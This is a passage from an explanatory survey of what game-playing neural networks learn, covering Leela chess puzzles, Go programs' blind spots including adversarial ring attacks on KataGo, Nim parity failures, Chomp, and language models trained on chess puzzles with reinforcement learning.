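A behavioural test would suggest that the network lacks the tactic in every forgotten puzzle, while a probe would detect the tactic in most of them. Neither result would show that the look-ahead affects the output without deciding it. Interventions can show that an agent uses a piece of knowledge, but that isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, because other knowledge may have more influence.

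Unlike the Hex agent that filled dead cells, Leela's network had a clear training incentive to use its knowledge. Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training procedure's search on the forgotten puzzles to see which moves training would have favored. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the network would have been trained to play the solution.

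This caution may itself be knowledge. In ordinary games, giving up a queen usually just loses the queen, so it makes sense for a network that can't check its own calculations to discount a line that begins that way. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary positions, its look-ahead correctly signals a winning sacrifice in 10 and wrongly signals one in 30 (invented numbers). A network that followed every signal would be wrong three times out of four. Puzzles don't reveal this error rate because people select them for having a winning move.

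The ratings give some support to the view that the preference for safety is sound. Most of the overriding happens in the last layer, and that layer adds about 600 Elo points in games played between the layers. Some of that gain may come from this preference, but the layer presumably does much else, and the steering results come from puzzles, not whole games. The evidence would be much stronger if the steered network also lost rating points in ordinary play.

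The network has learned the sound rule that sacrifices are usually bad, but it misapplied the rule in the mate-in-two by not adjusting for how little Black had to lose. The value output gave Black a 96.0% chance of losing before the move, so retreating the queen protected almost nothing. A human expert who is losing that badly looks for a gamble, and here the sacrifice wins by force.

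## Strong play and blind spots in Go

Tree search corrected nearly all the mistakes that Leela's chess network made in the forgotten puzzles. The strongest Go programs can misjudge which groups of stones are safe, one of the first things a beginner learns. Search corrects this fault much less well, even when a program runs ten million simulations for a single move.

### Groups, liberties and ladders

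In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround.

Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A single stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. A group with one liberty left is in atari.

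A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and dead if they can. The usual way to live is to surround two separate empty points, called eyes. Suppose a black group has two eyes and White has filled all its outside liberties. White can't capture the group by playing in one eye, because Black still has the other as a liberty and White's new stone has none. If the group had only one eye, White's stone there would fill the last liberty and capture the group.

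In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board, leaving it with one liberty after each move. Suppose White has a stone on c3, Black has stones on b3, c2, c4 and d2, and it is White's turn. White's only liberty is d3. If White extends there, the group has two liberties, e3 and d4. Black plays e3, White extends to d4, Black plays d5, White extends to e4, and the zigzag continues until White runs out of room at the edge of the board and loses the whole group. But if White already has a stone on g7, the fleeing group connects to it and gains too many liberties for Black to continue. Whether a ladder works can therefore depend on a single stone far from where it starts.

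### AlphaGo Zero's learning order

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero's play changed over three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. The network's input was the position of the stones over the last eight turns and which player was to move. The designers also built in the rules, the grid and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The network had to learn about liberties and eyes through self-play.

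After three hours of training, the program focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death and of territory, and by 70 hours they involved several battles at once.

Professionals have standard corner sequences, called joseki, that they consider roughly fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues recorded when five of these first occurred in self-play and how often they appeared afterwards. A first appearance is weak evidence of learning, since a program that explores at random will play many short sequences by accident, but a rise in frequency suggests that the program had learned to play the sequence. After 47 hours of training, the program's most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but it later switched to a new variation. A test of only the finished program might therefore have missed that it had once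 learned the standard version.

DeepMind (2017) described this as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. The evidence was mostly expert interpretation of the games, with no probes or interventions, so it shows only that AlphaGo Zero played as if it had these concepts.

A comparison with human data suggests that its knowledge also differed from that of professionals. A network with the same structure, trained on human games, predicted 54.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. Its network also predicted the results of professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The article's text says the human-trained network was better at this, but its table shows the reverse.)

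AlphaGo Zero progressed rapidly on other concepts but learned ladders much later in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

### Partial mastery of ladders

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured the problem in *ELF OpenGo*, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go that they built at Facebook. An early version had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The researchers collected 100 difficult ladder positions from games that this version had played online, then tested checkpoints from a new training run on those positions.

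Throughout training, the error rate generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each update) stayed fixed, rose when the researchers lowered the learning rate, and then fell again. The program still made mistakes late in training. Running 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600 usually reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

The program learned the middle of the game almost as fast as the end, and the opening only slightly later. Tian and colleagues had expected it to learn from the end backwards, because early in training the search can only determine who is winning when it reaches the last few moves. These small differences make it unlikely that distance from the final result explains why the program took so long to learn ladders.

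They suspect instead that convolutional networks lack a suitable structure for ladders and memorise specific situations. ELF OpenGo uses such a network, as AlphaZero does, in which each layer combines every point with its immediate neighbours. Facebook AI (2019) similarly suggests that the program learned ladders by brute force and could not generalise from individual examples the way people can.

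This explanation is plausible given the network's depth. A network of this size has about 40 convolutional layers, so information can easily cross the board. But a ladder from one corner to the opposite one takes more than 30 extensions. If the network worked out one extension per layer, it would need most of its layers for that ladder and would have to learn the same step again in each of them. Because its layers all have separate weights, it has no obvious way to apply one rule repeatedly, as a person does. Tian and colleagues did not test their explanation by training a different kind of network.

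### Go terms in the activations

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, probed ELF OpenGo's network for concepts that Go teachers use. They collected 10,000 games with move-by-move comments by volunteer reviewers. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments. They trained linear probes to predict from the network's activations whether the comment on a position mentioned any of 30 common Go terms. The network had not been trained on the comments.

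For comparison, they probed a network that had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, as in the capture-the-flag study, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Capture that could repeat forever | 0.80 | 0.86 |
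| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so terms that were easy to predict from one were easy to predict from the other. This is good evidence that a network doesn't need to imitate other players to represent these concepts. It is weaker evidence about which kind of training works better, because the networks also differed in strength, structure and input. For example, the imitation network was given the number of liberties as input, and ELF OpenGo was not.

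Many of the low scores are due more to the comments than to the networks. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because both players can see it. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to label cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board, the average scores were 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play one.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The researchers included 60 ordinary words as controls. Go terms were more predictable overall, but the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms in the table. The probe was presumably detecting situations where reviewers tend to use that word. Similarly, a probe for "joseki" might partly detect that the game is still in its opening.

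A good probe score can reveal little about how well an agent plays, as ladders show. ELF OpenGo's average probe score of 0.98 suggests that a probe could usually tell when a ladder was on the board, yet ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. Recognising the shape of a ladder is much easier than working out who wins it, and the right move depends on who wins.

### Frequent and important concepts on a small board

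Probes for human terms also can't show which of a network's own categories matter for winning. To test which ones do, *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) trained an agent from random weights against GnuGo, a traditional Go program, on a 7 × 7 board. An automatic method sorted the network's activations into 64 clusters, which the paper calls concepts. A second policy then learned to choose moves given only the current position's cluster.

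Pravetz measured how much a concept mattered by replacing the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever that concept was active. The unaltered agent won all its games against GnuGo.

| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

The most frequent concept was therefore far from the most important. C16 covered less than half as many positions as C47, but losing it reduced wins by about five times as much. One possible reason is that many positions have several good moves while others have only one. Counting how often a concept is active would not capture this difference.

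In a separate test, assigning a position to a different concept changed the move 69.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the concept was the second policy's only input. The study also doesn't establish what C16 represents or whether a Go player would recognise it.

The experiment's biggest weakness is its opponent, GnuGo. Another agent won 98% of its games against GnuGo with a policy that treated every position as the same concept and so barely responded to the board. A high win rate in this setting therefore needs very little Go knowledge, and the results may not apply to full-sized boards.

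### What KataGo receives as input

Most later research on weaknesses in Go programs concerns KataGo, a much stronger open-source program. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it through self-play from random moves, without human games. But the network's input contains more than the stones and the rules. It marks:

- stones with one, two or three liberties
- stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder
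- moves that catch the opponent in a ladder
- areas that are safe even if the opponent plays any number of moves in a row

Finding liberties or ladders in KataGo's activations would therefore not show that it had discovered them through training, just as finding castling rights in AlphaZero's would not. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. These targets come from its own games rather than human data, but they give much more specific feedback than a win or a loss. For example, if KataGo lost because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows which corner.

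Wu trained a version of KataGo without the extra inputs and without two small rules for finishing games. It still learned to play well, but needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The built-in features helped KataGo learn concepts faster that other programs had learned more slowly or, in the case of ladders, incompletely.

### An adversary that amateurs can beat

In ordinary games, KataGo is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it. This adversary started from random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could check which moves KataGo's network would choose in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

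The first adversary exploited the way finished games are scored. Play stops when both sides pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even dead ones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass before removing the adversary's dead stones. Humans would normally agree that those stones were dead, so the losses reflect scoring conventions more than how well KataGo plays Go.

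Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It also worked against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

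Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary easily, and it defeats KataGo only by steering the game into one kind of position.

### How KataGo misjudges a ring of stones

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. A human player would notice the danger and rescue the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, too late to save it.

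Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. A later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels. This suggests that the misjudgement occurs in those channels, but confirming it would require editing them and checking whether KataGo then defends the ring.

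*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports an explanation from KataGo's developer, David Wu. A convolutional network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and the rule may fail on larger groups.

A made-up rule shows how a ring could cause such a failure. Suppose each stone adds its own liberties to a running total and passes the total to the next stone. In a line of stones with three liberties, the total is three at the far end. In a ring with three liberties, the total can go round twice, so that each liberty is counted twice and the total is six. The network would then rate a group in serious danger as safe. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network contains this rule, but any rule that passes information between neighbours could have trouble with a loop.

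Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which also learned by self-play. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, and by normal standards it should have lost every game.

People have had more success with the adversary's method. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

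The ELF OpenGo result is the most relevant to what agents learn from scratch, because its network receives the positions of the stones and recent history without KataGo's extra features. Those features therefore can't be the only source of the problem.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded quickly by starting some self-play games from positions with a ring attack in progress. These made up 0.08% of games from December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped beating KataGo when KataGo used even modest search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 KataGo network running 4,096 simulations.

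Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others. In the first, a copy of KataGo learned to beat the current adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new copy, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the copy's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The second replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. The researchers trained the transformer on games it played against itself, and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move.

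After each defence, they trained new adversaries:

| Defence | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some version of the ring. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the transformer was a weaker player to begin with.

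The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since the agent only plays opponents with the same blind spots. They also mention work in which a hybrid of the two designs was less vulnerable than a convolutional network but could still be beaten. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so these results do not show whether current versions still have the weakness.

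Another adversary found an unrelated fault in the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit when the rule against repeating a board position stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations, though it did worse against deeper search. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

### Shallow knowledge or a limited range?

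KataGo may never have learned what makes a group safe. Alternatively, its knowledge may be sound for the positions that arise in self-play and fail only outside them, just as a doctor may not recognize a disease that doesn't occur in their country.

KataGo's strength is evidence for the second view. It could hardly beat every human if it often misjudged ordinary groups, since nearly every game depends on them. Networks also learned to resist any particular adversary with fairly little extra training, as we would expect if they had only lacked examples.

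*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern of errors in rare positions. The researchers used a network trained through self-play on 2,946 problems from a book, whose writers had therefore chosen the starting positions. The network guided a search that proves its answers, so the researchers could check the network's estimates against the truth. The better of two versions solved 83 of 106 problems from another book within five minutes each.

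The network's estimates tended to be wrong for rare patterns, such as when a player lets the opponent capture some stones in order to recapture in the space they leave. For one problem, the search found a second correct solution that the book doesn't give. The network's estimates were inaccurate for the first two moves of both solutions and correct from the third onward.

Another apparent error had more to do with the reward. In one problem, the program gave up two stones and lived with a small territory. The book counts this answer as a failure because a better move keeps more. But training had rewarded the program only for making a group safe, so it had no incentive to keep more territory, just as the Hex agent had no incentive to win quickly.

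Lack of experience explains the ring problem less well, however. If KataGo had only lacked examples, adding them should have fixed the problem. In the arms race, nearly a fifth of the training games were against an adversary that attacked rings, but the network still lost to new variants that differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. To a human, these differences are minor and the defence is about equally easy each time, because counting liberties works for a group of any shape. The network seems to have learned answers for particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

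Repeated training made KataGo harder to exploit when it ran many simulations per move. A separate adversary, trained only against the final network of the arms race, won 81% of games when that network ran 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won more than 95% at 4,096 against an undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could require an impractical amount of compute.

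The evidence best supports the view that KataGo has useful knowledge of group safety but not the concept that humans use. Its judgments match that concept in most positions, but an opponent who looks for exceptions can find them. It is unclear why training doesn't lead KataGo to the general rule. The rule may be hard for such networks to learn at all, which is easier to study in the simpler game of Nim.

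An adversary's success can also make the learned knowledge look narrower than it is. A 56% win rate against the May 2024 network shows that some rings still defeat it, but doesn't measure what share of all rings do. Testing a defended network on rings of random sizes and shapes that were not in its training would show how far its knowledge extends.

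## Nim: a simple rule that self-play does not find

KataGo never reliably learned to judge ring-shaped groups, but Go is so complicated that it is hard to tell why. In Nim, a short calculation identifies the winning moves in every position, so researchers can check exactly what an agent has learned. An AlphaZero-style agent trained on Nim through self-play often found the right move on a small board, but on a slightly larger one its network did little better than chance.

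### The complete solution

Nim is played with a row of heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901.

To use it, write the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and find the parity of each column, meaning whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Write 1 under each odd column and 0 under each even one. The result is called the nim-sum. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3:

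| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First heap | 3 = 011 | 1 = 001 |
| Second heap | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Third heap | 5 = 101 | 5 = 101 |
| Nim-sum | 010 | 000 |

A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can always win. The opponent must change exactly one heap, which flips at least one of its binary digits and makes at least one column odd. The player can then restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns. This always makes the heap smaller, because the leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

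### Five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used AlphaZero-style training to teach an agent Nim, and they extended the study in a 2026 revision. The smallest game started with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13.

The agent had the rules, a tree search and an input that listed every counter as present or removed, with markers between the heaps. For its network, Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM, a recurrent network which read the board one item at a time, because LSTMs can in theory compute parity. The search ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, depending on the number of heaps.

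They compared the policy's most probable move with the winning moves calculated from the nim-sum. They also checked whether the estimated value was positive in winning positions and negative in losing ones.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Well above random choice |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | Much smaller advantage |
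| 7 | 645,120 | Near 50% | Almost the same as random choice |

A better baseline for the value scores than a coin flip is a network that always predicts a win. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions have a nim-sum of zero, so this baseline would also be right 90% of the time. On seven heaps, it would be right in about 94% of all positions. The seven-heap network apparently hadn't even learned that most positions are winning. Its training games would not have taught it this, because the winner and loser alternate turns, so about half the positions in each game count as wins.

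The policy scores are better evidence of the decline, since a network can't pick winning moves just by knowing that most positions are winning.

The agents' Elo ratings against their earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, the rating climbed for about 420 rounds of training and then stalled. So the seven-heap agent got better at beating its earlier versions even though its network had learned almost nothing about the winning moves in general.

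Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the standard starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. Taking the whole heap of 2 wins, because every later move removes one heap of 1, so a champion only has to learn the first move. An expert also has to play correctly when some of the 1s are gone but the heap of 2 remains. It should take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of 1s is even and only one counter if the number is odd, so it has to determine the parity.

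### Four million simulations

In Hex, search seemed to find patterns before the network learned them, but it was much less reliable in Nim. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight. The value network correctly rated taking eight as a losing move, but the search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulations.

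A program that worked backwards through every position reachable from this one would have to check only 2,880. The agent had far more simulations than that, but its policy gave the winning move such a low probability that the search used them on other moves.

Search did better when the policy was less confident. In the six-heap position 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10, the winning move is to take the whole last heap. The policy's top four choices were all losing moves, but the first had only 47.4% probability. By 65,536 simulations, the search ranked the winning move first.

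At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy gave all moves about the same probability, and the estimated value was near zero for every move the agent considered. After four million simulations, none of the three winning moves had received more than 1.2% of the visits.

### Why parity gives no partial credit

Parity gives an agent no partial credit, meaning that knowing part of the rule does not improve its results. Suppose a network sees 20 binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and has to tell whether the number of 1s is odd. If it uses only 19 of them, it is right half the time, no better than if it ignored them all, because the remaining digit can always reverse the answer. Each column of the nim-sum has this property.

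In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero could learn the value of material gradually, because a network that detects only a missing queen already predicts results better than chance. This improves its play slightly, which gives it better games to learn from.

Parity occasionally matters in chess. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero a position built so that the pawn moves on one side of the board work like a small game of Nim. The policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But the value output rated the winning move correctly, and a search of only a few positions found it.

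Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, summarise a mathematical explanation that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah published in 2017. Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Suppose the answer is the parity of some of the n digits in the input, and the network has to find out which ones. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, and the gradient differs very little between them:

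variance of the gradient ≤ C / 2ⁿ

C is a constant that depends on the network's current weights. The limit is about a thousandth of C for 10 digits and about a billionth of C for 30. The gradient is then nearly the same whichever digits matter, so following it doesn't lead to the right ones. In the 2017 experiments, a simple network did no better than guessing once there were 30 digits.

This result assumes that every combination of digits is equally likely. Parity is easier to learn when some examples contain only a few 1s, because each 1 then has a more noticeable effect. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that training on these sparse examples first can help. Self-play in Nim produces some sparse examples without deliberate selection, because the board empties as the game goes on.

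Zhou and Riis also trained their Nim agent on a version of the game in which each player owns certain heaps and can take counters only from those. Whoever runs out first loses, so the best strategy is always to take one counter at a time. On the same five-heap board, with the same network and input format, the policy learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. This makes a basic fault in the training program unlikely. It is weaker evidence that parity was the problem. In the new game, a network that overlooks one heap can still often identify which player is ahead, but the game is also easier in other ways, such as having one simple rule that works on every turn.

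### Wrong labels from self-play

The value network learns from game results, and a late mistake can make a result misleading. Suppose a player turns 3, 4, 5 into 1, 4, 5, which leaves the opponent in a losing position. If the player later makes a mistake and loses, training will label 1, 4, 5 as a win for the opponent. Chess has the same problem, but a player who is a queen ahead can usually make a small mistake and still win. In Nim, almost any wrong move in a winning position gives the opponent a winning position.

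Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gives a formula for how quickly such errors hide the right answer. Suppose each of L moves has a probability ε of being an error that switches the winner. The chance that the game ends with the correct result is then:

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᴸ

Random seven-heap games last about 16 moves. At a 10% error rate, the result of a game that long would be correct only 51.4% of the time. Riis also says that a 1% error rate over 50 moves makes the result nearly a fair coin flip, but the formula gives 68%, which is still quite informative. The formula is also somewhat pessimistic for Nim, because a player who is already losing cannot make their position worse.

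Zhou and Riis (2023) measured how many labels could be wrong before a recurrent network failed to learn parity. They mixed sparse and dense examples and reduced the share of wrong labels as the network improved, as would happen in successful self-play. The network could learn with 20 digits even when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start, but with 100 digits, anything above 5% could prevent it from learning. The seven-heap board has 49 counters, and an untrained agent probably mislabels far more than 5% of positions.

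Wrong labels explain only part of the failure. Zhou and Riis repeated the five-heap experiment with the same search and training settings, but replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and the policy table was roughly twice as accurate as the policy network. Self-play therefore supplied enough information to learn many of the right moves on this board, but the network did not make good use of it. Tables can't generalize from one position to another, so this result doesn't show whether self-play would supply enough information on a much larger board.

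### Giving the network more to work with

Riis tested learning without wrong labels by training networks on a million positions, each with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and labelled with all its winning moves. The networks received the heap sizes in binary, which should also have made the task easier. Even so, a network that saw only the current position picked a winning move in about 8% of test positions, close to the rate for random moves. A network that also saw the previous position eventually reached more than 99.9%.

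The extra position helped because it always had a nim-sum of zero, so the network only had to cancel the opponent's last change. Suppose the opponent faces heaps of 1, 4 and 5 and reduces the 5 to 3. In binary, this changes 101 to 011, which flips the first two digits. Reducing the 4 to 2 changes 100 to 010, which flips the same two digits and restores a nim-sum of zero.

This method keeps a winning player ahead but doesn't give an agent a way to find its first winning move. The network also learned it slowly. Accuracy stayed near 54% for many passes through the data before rising, possibly because the network first exploited a slight imbalance in one digit of the nim-sum.

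Riis also found a way to extract the nim-sum from complete simulated games. If both players always take one counter, the game lasts as many moves as there are counters, so who wins shows whether the total is odd. This gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. The other digits come from games in which players take 2, 4 or 8 counters whenever they can. Riis trained a network to imitate these four ways of playing, and the results of its games correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as winning or losing. With only the games in which players take one counter, accuracy was 76.8%.

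Both methods depend on human knowledge of Nim. Riis chose the positions for the first and designed the four ways of playing for the second, and does not claim that self-play would discover either.

There is also a theoretical limit on what some networks can represent. Riis proved that a network with a fixed number of layers, and weights of fixed range and precision, can't play perfectly from the current position alone on boards of every size, unless the network becomes impractically large. The proof concerns ever larger boards, so it doesn't explain a failure on seven heaps.

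Small networks can represent the rule on small boards. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with hand-set weights that computes the nim-sum of three heaps with up to seven counters each. A check of every possible reply confirmed that the network never loses from the 448 winning positions.

### Chomp and Connect Four

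Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, although finding that size can be very hard. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero-style agents on another impartial game, Chomp. Players start with a rectangular grid and take turns choosing a square and removing it, along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

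On square boards of 9 × 9 and 10 × 10, the agent chose the right move on every winning turn of the games that Kong and colleagues examined. A square board has a simple solution, which is to leave one row and one column of equal length and then copy the opponent's moves. No such trick works on the slightly longer boards, where the agent got the first move wrong in all 60 test games. Kong and colleagues then tried adding recent positions to the input, as Riis had done for Nim, and separately adding a solver's best moves to the training targets. They ran the same test on Connect Four, which is not impartial, but without the extra positions. The table shows how often each agent's moves agreed with the solver:

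| Game | Self-play alone | Recent positions added | Solver's moves added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | Not tested | 84.9% |

Recent positions didn't help in Chomp, perhaps because one move can remove a large part of the grid, so there is no simple change to cancel. Training on the solver's moves helped a great deal, which shows that the network could learn much better play from a better training signal, but an agent trained this way is no longer learning from scratch. Even then, on the 10 × 11 board, it played perfectly from the starting position but chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions.

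Kong and colleagues also measured one kind of wrong label. In the Chomp games of agents trained by self-play alone, players won from only 3% to 4% of the positions that the solver rated as lost. That error rate is low for agents that played so poorly, but it was measured only at the end of training and doesn't count winning positions that players lost.

### Network, training signal or search?

Too little network capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle on boards this small. Zhou and Riis report that an LSTM with 16 units, an eighth as many as in their Nim agent, learned the parity of 20 random digits perfectly. The nim-sum is more complicated because it combines several parities, but the hand-built network shows that calculating it requires nothing unusual.

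The main difficulty seems to be getting a network to learn the rule through small improvements. This failed in Riis's experiment even with perfect labels, so the training signal can't be the only problem. Self-play adds to the difficulty because an agent that can't tell winning positions from losing ones plays badly and produces misleading results to train on. Search could correct this by finding the winning moves, but the same network guides the search. In Chomp, the training signal seems to matter more, since adding the solver's moves fixed most of the errors.

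Limited training and search may also explain Zhou and Riis's failure on seven heaps. They seem to have trained on about 50,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess, and their search was much smaller. They did not test networks designed to ignore the order of the heaps, or newer versions of AlphaZero's search. They present the study as a diagnosis, not as proof that AlphaZero-style agents can't master Nim.

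### Easy for people, hard for agents

In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis calls Nim a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Nim is far simpler than chess for people but may be harder for a self-play agent, because in chess every small gain in knowledge helps. A game's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can learn from scratch.

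The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the agents had to find the rule from the results of their games, while most people who can play Nim perfectly learned it from someone else. Very few people would discover it just by playing.

Parity also doesn't separate what self-play can learn from what it can't. Networks can learn parity when the input is short or the examples come in a helpful order, and the Connect Four agent fell short of perfect play in a game that isn't built on parity.

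## Language models that learn chess by reinforcement

Unlike the Nim agents, which learned only from their own games, language models start with grammar, general knowledge and a little chess from pretraining on huge amounts of text. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train such models on chess. The first results suggested that reinforcement can't make up for chess knowledge that a model lacks, which is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero's success, since it started with even less.

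### Training on puzzles

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt contained the position, the legal moves and a short reminder of how the pieces move, and the model had to write out its reasoning before choosing a move.

The model made eight attempts at each position, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared them with each other:

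Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes an attempt more likely if its Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of eight attempts is right, its A is about 2.65 and each of the others has an A of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that position.

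Hwang and colleagues tried two rewards. The sparse one was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The dense one was the chance of winning after the move, estimated by a separate chess network trained on 15 billion Stockfish evaluations. With the dense reward, the model can still learn from a group of eight wrong moves, because some are worse than others.

The dense reward generally worked better, and two of the three models failed completely with the sparse reward. But every model levelled off at about 25–30% on 10,000 new puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Chess networks rated 1800 solve 66.5%. The models had learned something, since random legal moves solve only 0.7% of a similar set, according to *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025).

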